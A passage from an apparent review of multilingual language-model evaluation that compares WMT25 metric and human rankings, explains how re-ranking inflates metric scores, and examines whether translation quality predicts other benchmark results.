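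Using two copies of one model could also hide bad writing. If a model consistently uses the wrong Yoruba word for "list", its copy may interpret the word correctly while a Yoruba speaker would not. Researchers could address both problems by giving every model's descriptions to the same reader, either a person or a strong model from another family. Differences in success would then come from the writing, and no model could benefit from being read by a copy that makes the same mistakes.

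## The same translations ranked by metrics and by people

At the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), metrics and people score the same translations, so only the measure differs between the two rankings. In 2025, 36 teams entered systems and the organisers added 24 more systems, including general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The organisers released an automatic ranking in August and the official human ranking in November.

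The metric and human rankings have different winners. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with only 7 billion parameters, came first on the metrics in every language pair but one. Human judges placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs they evaluated.

### How the two rankings were made

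*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined five metrics to produce its automatic ranking. Two were language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, prompted to score each translation without a reference translation. The other three were learned metrics. MetricX and XCOMET use a reference, while CometKiwi uses only the source text and the translation, an approach researchers call quality estimation.

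The five metrics have different scales, so the organisers converted each score:

converted score = (score − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)

If the median is 80, the best score 90 and the 25th percentile 70, a system with 85 gets 0.25. One broken system with a score of 5 would hardly change this, but it would squeeze all the good systems together on a scale running from the worst score to the best. The organisers then averaged the five converted scores and rescaled the result to get AutoRank, which is 1 for the best system and the total number of systems for the worst. A system's AutoRank can differ from its position. GPT-4.1 had an AutoRank of 6.7 in Egyptian Arabic but was tenth.

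For most language pairs, the human ranking relies on error span annotation. Annotators mark every error in a paragraph as minor or major, then score the paragraph from 0 to 100 with those errors in mind. A system's result is its average score. The organisers compared systems paragraph by paragraph with a significance test to decide which differences are real.

People scored only about half of the texts, those that the systems had translated most differently. They also scored only about 18 systems per language pair, selected by AutoRank. These were the eight highest-ranked openly licensed models with at most 20 billion parameters, plus the highest-ranked of the remaining systems. If the metrics underrated a system badly enough, it was left out of the human evaluation.

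### Japanese and Egyptian Arabic

These are some of the results for English into Japanese, with each system's position among the 18 that people scored:

| System | AutoRank | Position | Human score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 1 | 79.9 | 7 |
| In2x | 2.3 | 2 | 77.8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 3 | 85.8 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 4 | 83.7 | 5 |
| KIKIS | 3.2 | 6 | 76.2 | 13= |
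| Algharb | 3.3 | 7 | 85.7 | 2 |
| Mistral Medium | 5.5 | 10 | 84.8 | 3 |
| UvA-MT | 6.5 | 15 | 79.3 | 8= |

Kendall's tau between the two full rankings is 0.48. From the metric ranking to the human one, In2x fell furthest, by ten places, and Mistral Medium rose by seven. Choosing from the top two on the metrics would have missed all six systems that people rated highest.

In Egyptian Arabic, the orders are closer to opposite than to equal, with a tau of −0.20:

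| System | AutoRank | Position | Human score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 1 | 3.2 | 12= |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 16= |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3 | 3.2 | 12= |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 8 | 60.6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 10 | 77.0 | 1 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 15 | 74.0 | 2 |
| IRB-MT | 11.1 | 17 | 51.9 | 6 |

Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian. Quality estimation metrics usually have no information about which language the translation should be in, so a good sentence in the wrong variety can score well. The annotators evidently treated such sentences as failed translations. An Egyptian reader would understand most of the text, so a score of 3 reflects the failure to follow the instruction more than inaccuracy. SmolLM2 failed in the same way when it answered in English in the *MiniLingua* tests, but here the learned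 metrics didn't detect the failure.

### Selecting translations with a metric

The organisers had warned in August that their ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking. Such a system generates many candidate translations and submits the one with the best score on some metric. In quality-estimation re-ranking, the metric scores each candidate against the source text. Here are four invented candidates:

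| Candidate | Real quality | Metric's error | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | −3 | 77 |
| 2 | 78 | +1 | 79 |
| 3 | 76 | +5 | 81 |
| 4 | 74 | 0 | 74 |

The system submits candidate 3, which has a metric score of 81 and a real quality of 76. A candidate picked at random would have an average metric score of 77.75 and an average quality of 77. Re-ranking often improves quality, because a decent metric is right more often than not. But it also selects for the metric's errors, so the score rises by more than the quality. If the organisers then use a related metric that makes the same errors, they will overrate the system too.

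Minimum Bayes risk decoding needs no quality estimate. It treats the other candidates as if they were references, and picks the candidate y that is on average most similar to them:

average similarity of y = (u(y, y₁) + u(y, y₂) + … ) / number of other candidates

The function u is normally a metric such as COMET. In this example, it is simply the share of the six words that match, position by position:

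| Candidate | Similarity to the other three | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The team won the last match | 5/6, 5/6, 4/6 | 0.78 |
| The team won the final match | 5/6, 4/6, 3/6 | 0.67 |
| The team won the last game | 5/6, 4/6, 3/6 | 0.67 |
| The crew gained the last match | 4/6, 3/6, 3/6 | 0.56 |

The method picks the first sentence and avoids the one that differs most from the others. But when u is a learned metric, the method also favours whatever that metric overrates.

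A developer can get the same effect by using a metric as the reward in training. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers took its rewards from a larger version of XCOMET and from a language model prompted in the same way as the organisers' two judges. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may explain its fall in the human ranking, though people still rated it second in Czech and Russian.

The clearest sign of the bias is in the Italian results for two systems with the same base. Laniqo's team adapted EuroLLM-9B, a European open model, and added both kinds of re-ranking. The organisers also tested EuroLLM-9B without these changes:

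| English into Italian | EuroLLM-9B | Laniqo |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| MetricX (closer to zero is better) | −6.8 | −4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Human score | 56.6 | 53.4 |

Laniqo had the highest XCOMET score of all 33 systems and the lowest human score of the 18 that people judged. The adaptation also included further training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of re-ranking, but they show that a large gain on two learned metrics can come with a slight drop in human scores.

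Some re-ranked systems still do well with human judges. Algharb and Wenyiil used both methods, and people ranked them second and fourth in Japanese. The year before, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that Unbabel-Tower70B had also come first on the automatic scores in every language, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them.

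### Which metrics agreed with people

AutoRank hides large differences between its five ingredients. The preliminary report gives the score on each metric, so one can calculate Kendall's tau with the human order separately:

| Metric | Japanese | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Command A as judge | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| XCOMET | 0.21 | −0.41 |
| MetricX | 0.07 | −0.29 |
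| CometKiwi | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| AutoRank | 0.48 | −0.20 |

In both languages, GPT-4.1 alone would have given a better ranking than the average of all five. Its prompt named the target language, which probably helped in Egyptian Arabic, where its five highest-scoring systems were also the five that people ranked highest. But it scored Shy-hunyuan-MT only nine points below GPT-4.1's translations, while people scored the two 74 points apart.

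The learned metrics may look worse here than they are, because many teams had optimised their systems for metrics of this kind. The organisers had added six of the 18 systems for Japanese. Among those six, the rankings from XCOMET and the GPT-4.1 judge match the human ranking equally well, with a tau of 0.53. Six systems give only 15 pairs to compare, but the result suggests that XCOMET misranked mainly the submitted systems.

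WMT also runs a competition for metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at scoring whole systems, while older metrics that use reference translations did better at scoring individual segments. The best metric for ranking models may therefore not be the best for finding bad sentences. The 2026 findings paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is titled in part "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which suggests that good judges need not be as large as GPT-4.1.

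The metrics also often contradict one another. Kocmi and colleagues sorted the translations of each paragraph into ten equal groups by score, once per metric. In 56% of cases, two metrics put the same translation at least four groups apart.

**Low-resource languages.** Learned metrics have been trained on few human judgements in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, or in Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. The organisers considered these metrics untested in both languages and ranked the systems by chrF++ alone, even though Kocmi and colleagues note that chrF++, like BLEU, has repeatedly matched human judgements poorly.

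The automatic ranking agreed well with the human one in Bhojpuri, where tau is 0.68, and poorly in Maasai, where it is 0.19. Human scores for the Bhojpuri systems ranged from 1.7 (useless) to 94.9 (nearly perfect), and even a crude metric can sort systems that far apart. In Maasai, no system scored above 10, and many wrote Swahili instead. The professional translation got only 9.6, and the annotators hardly agreed with each other, so the human ranking is no more reliable than the automatic one.

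Language models can also score translations inaccurately in languages they handle less well. Command A, which does not officially support Icelandic, scored the human translation into Icelandic 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. People rated that translation about ten points above the best system's.

Pokharel and colleagues translated only into English, and none of WMT25's 16 human-evaluated pairs has English as the target, so these results don't directly test their BLEU scores. But if five modern metrics can disagree this much, a small lead on a single older metric such as BLEU is weak evidence that people would prefer the leading model.

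### How reliable the human ranking is

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score ten of the Japanese entries again, on 97 passages. The translators saw several translations of a passage side by side instead of one at a time. These are the results with three on the screen:

| Entry | Official human score | Position | New score | Position |
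|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 89.2 | 1 | 81.3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 2 | 83.2 | 1 |
| Algharb | 85.7 | 3 | 82.6 | 2 |
| Mistral Medium | 84.8 | 4 | 76.1 | 7 |
| CommandA-WMT | 82.2 | 5 | 78.1 | 5 |
| Claude 4 | 79.3 | 6= | 78.9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.3 | 6= | 77.1 | 6 |

The last three places, not shown here, stayed the same. The human translation lost its lead, and most of Mistral Medium's surprising success in the first ranking disappeared. The new test left out the literary texts and used different annotators, so the change in method is only one possible cause.

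For the nine machine systems, tau between the official and new human rankings is 0.75. The GPT-4.1 judge's ranking has a tau of 0.75 with the official ranking and 0.83 with the new one. With only nine systems, the difference between 0.75 and 0.83 means little. But since the two human rankings don't match each other perfectly, we can hardly expect a metric to match either one perfectly.

Individual judgements vary much more than these averages. When the translators saw one translation at a time, two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average. When they saw three side by side, the difference fell to 17 points and the time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds. Side-by-side scoring has a small bias, because a translation tends to score lower next to a better one.

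Some errors by human annotators are systematic. In the Serbian evaluation, which asked for Cyrillic, annotators marked every word in some Latin-script translations as wrong but scored those translations anywhere from 10 to 90. They also missed nonexistent words in translations. A translation researcher who rescored 40 documents concluded that two systems may have received unfairly low scores because of their script.

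The same researcher also marked especially natural and idiomatic passages, which ordinary error annotation ignores. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most, at 5.7% of its words, followed by the human translation with about 4%. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 had around 1% or less. If annotators only look for errors, a stiff but correct translation scores higher than a lively one with one error. These were one person's judgments, but they may help explain why the professional translations were in the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

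The time required also limits human evaluation. Based on the published times, annotators for 14 of the language pairs worked about 2,100 hours in total, or 150 hours per pair. At that rate, comparing 18 systems in the 203 translation directions that Pokharel and colleagues tested would take about 30,000 hours.

For 2026, the organisers adopted the side-by-side method. They also announced that they would no longer use metrics to choose which systems people evaluate (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). The references for the metrics competition are now machine translations that people have corrected or that people or programs have selected (WMT, 2026).

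In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) used a language model to rank the 2026 entries without reference translations. Corrected machine translations had an average position of 1.3, the best of any entry, while human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the model may be biased towards translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as machine translations tend to. Kim, Park and Kim say that only human scores can separate these explanations.

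### Borrowing the habits of translation research

Kreutzer and colleagues argue that researchers who evaluate multilingual language models are running into problems that translation researchers already know. They recommend testing whether differences are significant, looking at individual languages as well as averages, publishing prompts and outputs, and checking automatic judges against human ratings.

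Egyptian Arabic shows why a significance test can't replace human evaluation. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the second-best system on XCOMET by 0.388 to 0.345, but the metric was favoring translations in the wrong language. A larger test set would only have made that lead more certain, without revealing the problem.

The amount of human checking needed depends on the size of the error, so covering 200 languages need not mean paying for a large study in each. An Egyptian Arabic speaker could have spotted the wrong variety of Arabic within a few paragraphs, whereas telling Gemini and GPT-4.1 apart in Japanese, where they differ by two points, takes hundreds of judgements. A short check in every language would catch large errors, and finer comparisons could be limited to the few languages with a budget for them.

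Publishing the outputs takes little effort and lets others run such checks later. The outputs would also help explain odd classification results, such as the EMMA-500 models' low scores on SIB-200 and Aya-101's two scores of zero on AfroBench.

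## The case that translation predicts everything else

Even a quick human check in each of 200 languages takes a lot of organising, so an easy-to-run automatic measure of how well a model handles a language would be valuable. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez et al., 2026) proposes using translation quality. If a model's translation scores predict how well it does everything else, the disagreements between tests may matter much less than the cases so far suggest.

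### Fourteen models and nine benchmarks

Issaka and colleagues tested 14 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Phi. The models translated from English into the languages of three collections (FLORES-200, WMT24++ and NTREX). The researchers scored the translations with seven metrics and compared the results with the models' scores on nine benchmarks.

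Each comparison plots one model's scores, with a point for every language, translation score on one axis and benchmark score on the other. Pearson's correlation (r) is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they show no linear trend.

Their main example is Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Each metric has 27 correlations for this model, one for every pairing of a benchmark with a translation collection. The medians are 0.91 for XCOMET, 0.89 for MetricX, 0.87 for SSA-COMET, 0.79 for BLEU and 0.63 for chrF++. Two older metrics based on matching words, ROUGE-L and METEOR, have medians of 0.66 and 0.62. By benchmark, the medians are:

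| Benchmark | Task | Languages (with FLORES-200) | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMMLU | school and university questions | 17 | 0.92 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a text continues | 30 | 0.87 |
| Belebele | reading comprehension | 115 | 0.83 |
| Global MMLU | school and university questions | 14 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA | choosing true answers over common myths | 31 | 0.76 |
| MLQA | finding the answer in a passage | 6 | 0.76 |
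| AfriXNLI | deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 17 | 0.72 |
| MGSM | maths problems | 10 | 0.72 |
| INCLUDE | exam questions, many on local knowledge | 44 | 0.62 |

The most impressive result is for Belebele, where SSA-COMET reaches a correlation of 0.94 over 115 languages. Phi-4's accuracy in these languages runs from 25% in Shan, which is pure guessing, to 90% in Chinese, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. A correlation of 0.94 reduces the typical error in predicting a language's accuracy to

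20 × √(1 − 0.94²) ≈ 7 points

The correlation is almost as high (0.93, over 85 languages) when the translations come from NTREX, a collection of news texts, instead of FLORES-200, the source of Belebele's passages. The shared text therefore probably doesn't explain the match.

Issaka and colleagues point out that quirks of the learned metrics can't explain the whole relationship, because BLEU, which only counts matching words, still has a median of 0.79. chrF++ may do worse partly because it gives low scores even to good translations into Chinese, Phi-4's best language on Belebele.

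The researchers think that translation and the other tasks share two steps. A model has to turn text in the language into an internal form that different languages share, and later turn the result back into words. A model that translates well can evidently do both, so it can use its knowledge and reasoning in that language. The link between alignment with English and test scores in the 44-language study fits this explanation.

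### How far the result extends

Issaka and colleagues combined all 14 models, plotted multiple-choice and generative benchmarks separately, and found that the relationship held from the smallest models to the largest. Results for individual models vary more. Llama 3.3 70B and most of the Qwen models resemble Phi-4 on the African benchmarks, but few or none of their correlations with MGSM are statistically significant. The pattern nearly disappears in the smallest Gemma 3, which has 1 billion parameters. That is unsurprising if the model is close to guessing in most languages, but the pattern also breaks down in the 27-billion-parameter version, where SSA-COMET and MGSM have a correlation of −0.74.

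Phi-4 is therefore a favourable example. Issaka and colleagues chose it as representative because its results were stable, but they also note that its correlations are strong even on benchmarks that were problematic for other models.

The evidence on generative benchmarks is thin. Only two of the nine benchmarks, MGSM and MLQA, require the model to write an answer rather than pick from given ones. Phi-4's median correlations on these two, 0.72 and 0.76, are within the range of the other seven. But its MLQA scores are between 0.00 and 0.03 F1 in all six languages, so the high correlation with MetricX (0.95) depends on small differences between near-zero scores.

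Phi-4's MGSM scores are strange too. It solves 39% of the problems in Spanish and 29% in Japanese but only 2% in Russian and 6% in Chinese, although it answers 88% of the Belebele questions correctly in Russian and 90% in Chinese. The model was instructed to answer without writing out its reasoning, and it may often not have followed that instruction in Russian and Chinese. Whatever the reason, these two benchmarks can't show that translation predicts other kinds of writing.

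Some of the other correlations are also low. METEOR scores on FLORES-200 translations correlate with MLQA at only 0.26. SSA-COMET, a metric designed for African languages, correlates with AfriXNLI at 0.42 on FLORES-200 and 0.37 on NTREX.

At the other extreme, some correlations close to 1 are weak evidence. WMT24++ shares only three target languages (French, Swahili and Zulu) with AfriMMLU and AfriXNLI, and the 14 correlations based on them range from 0.91 to 1.00. Two unrelated sets of three random numbers have a correlation of at least 0.95 about one time in ten. Leaving these 14 correlations out hardly changes the overall result, with XCOMET's median falling from 0.91 to 0.90.

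A bigger problem is that a few languages with outlying scores can produce a high correlation by themselves. AfriMMLU has the highest median, but 15 of its 17 languages have scores between 29% and 39%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. French, at 65%, accounts for three quarters of the variance. Any translation metric that puts French far ahead will get a high correlation, even if it orders the African languages badly.

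Issaka and colleagues also calculated Phi-4's medians separately for high-, medium- and low-resource languages:

| Benchmark | All languages | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| INCLUDE | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.915 |
| AfriMMLU | 0.92 | – | 0.815 | −0.075 |
| AfriXNLI | 0.72 | – | 0.44 | −0.15 |

On AfriMMLU, translation quality does not predict which low-resource languages Phi-4 handles best. On Belebele, it predicts scores well except among high-resource languages, where the scores are all fairly high and vary little. The researchers advise caution with these figures because some of the groups are small.

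### Perfect correlations and opposite rankings

All these correlations compare languages within one model. Someone choosing a model needs to compare models within one language, which is a different calculation and can have a different result. Here are two invented models in three languages:

| | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | BLEU, A | BLEU, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 90 | 80 | 30 | 40 |
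| Second language | 70 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Third language | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

Within each model, accuracy and BLEU fall together in equal steps from one language to the next, so their correlation is exactly 1. Yet in every language, model A has the higher accuracy and model B has the higher BLEU score. Choosing a classifier by its BLEU score would therefore select the less accurate model in all three languages.

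Pooling the models doesn't solve this. The correlation across all six pairs of scores is still 0.66, because the languages differ more than the models do. A correlation over many models and languages can therefore be high even when the two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders in every language.

A reversal can have an ordinary cause. Suppose model A translates as well as model B but adds a comment to every translation, which lowers its BLEU score by 10 points in every language. Its BLEU scores would still correlate with its accuracy as strongly as before, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. Many of the failures in earlier sections affected most languages at once, so a correlation within one model could easily fail to reflect them.

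Real models can differ in this way too. The 14 models Issaka and colleagues studied include Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. The base versions of these two models ranked in opposite orders on multilingual MMLU and translation.

The evidence supports using translation to find the languages in which a given model is weak. Phi-4 scores 35% or less in 26 of the 115 Belebele languages it was tested on, and a translation test would pick out most of them. But the evidence doesn't support using Swahili XCOMET scores to choose between Phi-4 and another model for reading comprehension in Swahili.

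### A common cause in the amount of text

Translation and other abilities may rise and fall together because both depend on how much text a model has seen in each language. *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?* (Guo and Sasano, March 2026) tested six models in languages that each make up more than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It used Belebele, MMLU-ProX (a harder multilingual version of MMLU), and round-trip translation, in which a model translates an English sentence into another language and back and is scored on how similar the result is to the original.

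They correlated the scores with the logarithm of the number of web pages in each language and with the language's distance from English in sentence structure. These are the ranges over the six models:

| Test | Web pages | Distance from English | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.28 to 0.76 | −0.41 to −0.60 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| MMLU-ProX | 0.50 to 0.82 | −0.59 to −0.78 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
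| Round-trip translation | 0.20 to 0.51 | −0.60 to −0.72 | 0.70 to 0.74 |

The combined figures are slightly inflated because Guo and Sasano chose the weighting that gave the highest correlation each time. Still, the same two properties of a language help predict results on all three tests for every model.

Over a wider range of languages, the amount of text alone is a strong predictor. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, found a correlation of 0.86 between a language's share of Common Crawl, on a logarithmic scale, and its average translation score in 29 languages, from German to Fijian. Suppose that reading comprehension depends on web text just as strongly and that the two abilities have nothing else in common. Their correlation would still be

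0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74

That is less than the 0.94 for Phi-4 on Belebele, so translation scores probably capture something that a count of web pages doesn't. But much of the correlation could come from Spanish being easier than Fijian for every model on every test, and that part wouldn't help in choosing a model.

The non-English versions of HellaSwag and TruthfulQA are machine translations, which are probably worse in languages with little text. Garbled questions could therefore be another reason that a model's scores on these benchmarks fall in the same languages as its translation score.

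A translation test can be more informative than a count of web pages, as it is for Maltese. Maltese has one of the smallest shares of Common Crawl in the M-GATE study, but its average translation score is about 0.74 out of 1, well above what its web presence would predict. Burkert and colleagues suggest that the high score may come from carefully translated texts and public investment, since Maltese is an official EU language. But translated texts may help translation more than other abilities. The EMMA-500 models showed that training on sentence pairs can raise BLEU while topic classification gets worse.

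### Comparing models instead of languages

M-GATE is the most extensive comparison across models. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models on round-trip translation and grammar, many of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 82 configurations. Three language models from different companies judged the round trips by comparing the original English text with the English text that came back. On a sample of 300, their average score had a correlation of 0.78 with the average score from three professional linguists.

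The grammar test is a classification task in which a model decides whether a sentence is grammatical. Half of the sentences contain an error. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

Across the configurations, grammar and translation scores have a correlation of 0.56, and their Spearman (rank) correlation is 0.63. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.63 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.45, which means the two tests rank more than a quarter of all pairs of configurations in opposite orders. That tau is close to the 0.42 between SIB-200 and BLEU for the 32 models that Ji and colleagues tested.

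Translation scores therefore predict the grammar ranking to some extent, with large exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5 family is among the best at translation but weak at grammar. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort has the best translation score, 0.82, but its grammar score is 0.18, half that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mistral's models are among the weakest at translation but in the upper half on grammar.

The order can even reverse between two settings of one model. Turning on reasoning raised the translation score of xAI's Grok 4.20 by 0.085 but cut its accuracy on grammar from 60% to 49%. Burkert and colleagues found that the drop came from worse judgements, not from the form of the answers. About a third of the answers with reasoning didn't begin with a clear yes or no, but a second program recovered the intended answer in every case.

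The grammar test is unusually hard, which limits how far its results generalise. Professional linguists wrote sentences around features that English lacks, then kept those that a panel of existing models got wrong. The panel included OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the selection may have disadvantaged related models. On ordinary errors, the gap between the two leaders is much smaller, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 0.94 and GPT-5.5 scoring 0.90. A less adversarial classification test could agree better with translation.

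The correlation also uses each model's average over all languages. Burkert and colleagues publish the scores for individual languages, so other researchers could repeat the comparison in Thai or Swahili alone. With only 100 grammar sentences per language, the results would vary a good deal by chance.

The range of models matters as well. In a group that runs from very small models to very large ones, the large ones tend to do better at everything, so almost any two tests will correlate. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, avoided this by comparing three models of a similar standard, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without extended reasoning. They compared four scores:

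- the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers
- round-trip translation through seven widely spoken languages
- INCLUDE, one of the benchmarks in the study by Issaka and colleagues
- MT-AIME24, a set of competition maths problems in many languages

Translation scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the users' ratings, compared with −0.26 for INCLUDE and −0.09 for MT-AIME24. With reasoning switched on, the models did much better on INCLUDE and MT-AIME24, but users often rated them no higher.

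These figures also limit how well translation and INCLUDE can agree. For six models without ties, a Spearman correlation of 0.94 means that swapping two neighbours in one order gives the other. That swap can raise the correlation with INCLUDE from −0.26 to at most 0.03. Across languages, however, INCLUDE had a median correlation of 0.62 with Phi-4's translation scores, and of 0.69 to 0.77 with XCOMET and MetricX on FLORES-200.

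So translation can predict in which languages a model will do well on INCLUDE without predicting which model will do best. Skorobogat and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Most of the INCLUDE errors they examined came from missing knowledge, not from misunderstanding the question, and the models' INCLUDE scores closely followed their scores on an English knowledge test. Six configurations of three models are far too few to establish whether translation predicts the models' ranking on INCLUDE, and a larger group might show a moderate correlation. The agreement with users' ratings is less likely to be luck, since only six of the 720 possible orders match them that well.

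*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compares models within one language at a time, checking benchmark rankings against user ratings in each of five languages. Agreement with users for one benchmark varied considerably between languages. Science and maths tests generally agreed better with users than inference and question-answering tests did, which seems to conflict with the result for MT-AIME24. A wider range of model strengths or the choice of tests could explain the difference.

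*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) also compared models on FLORES and the question-answering test TyDiQA. Models performed so differently on the two that the paper recommends against treating multilingual ability as a single skill. Scores on two programming tests in the same study had a Spearman correlation of 0.78.

None of these studies compares translation with another task across models within one language. Issaka and colleagues could use their existing scores to rank their 14 models by XCOMET and by Belebele accuracy for each language, then calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Repeating this with only models of similar size would show how much of the agreement comes from large models outperforming small ones.

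### Translation as a first screen

Issaka and colleagues propose translation as a first screen, not a replacement for other benchmarks. Developers would score a model's translations in as many languages as possible, then run specific tests where the results or the planned use call for them. The researchers recommend XCOMET as the default metric and advise against relying on translation scores alone when deciding whether to release a model, particularly in medicine, law or education.

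The researchers list several reservations about their evidence. They tested translation only out of English, with a single prompt. The texts are mostly standard written language, so good scores may not carry over to dialect or informal conversation. Learned metrics may be unreliable in languages with few human judgements. Contamination could also have affected the scores, and a correlation can't establish that better translation causes better results elsewhere.

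Testing only translation out of English makes the screen stricter than some uses require. Work on the translation barrier suggests that a model may understand a language it writes badly, so it could still sort customer messages in that language. A low score is a reason to test the model on the real task before ruling the language out. For classification, translation into English might be the better screen.

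The paper also raises the hope of rapid assessment in thousands of languages, but its translation datasets cover only about 200, or 3% of the world's 7,000. Screening models by translation adds little for topic classification, since SIB-200 already tests this in the languages of FLORES-200. It is more useful for tasks such as summarisation or answering exam questions, which have tests in far fewer languages, although the evidence is weakest for the generative tasks among these.

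Round-trip translation could cover more languages because it needs only English sentences, not reference translations. It has the same weakness as MUG-Eval's pairs of identical models, since a model can undo its own errors when it translates back into English. A speaker of the language would still have to read some of the translations.
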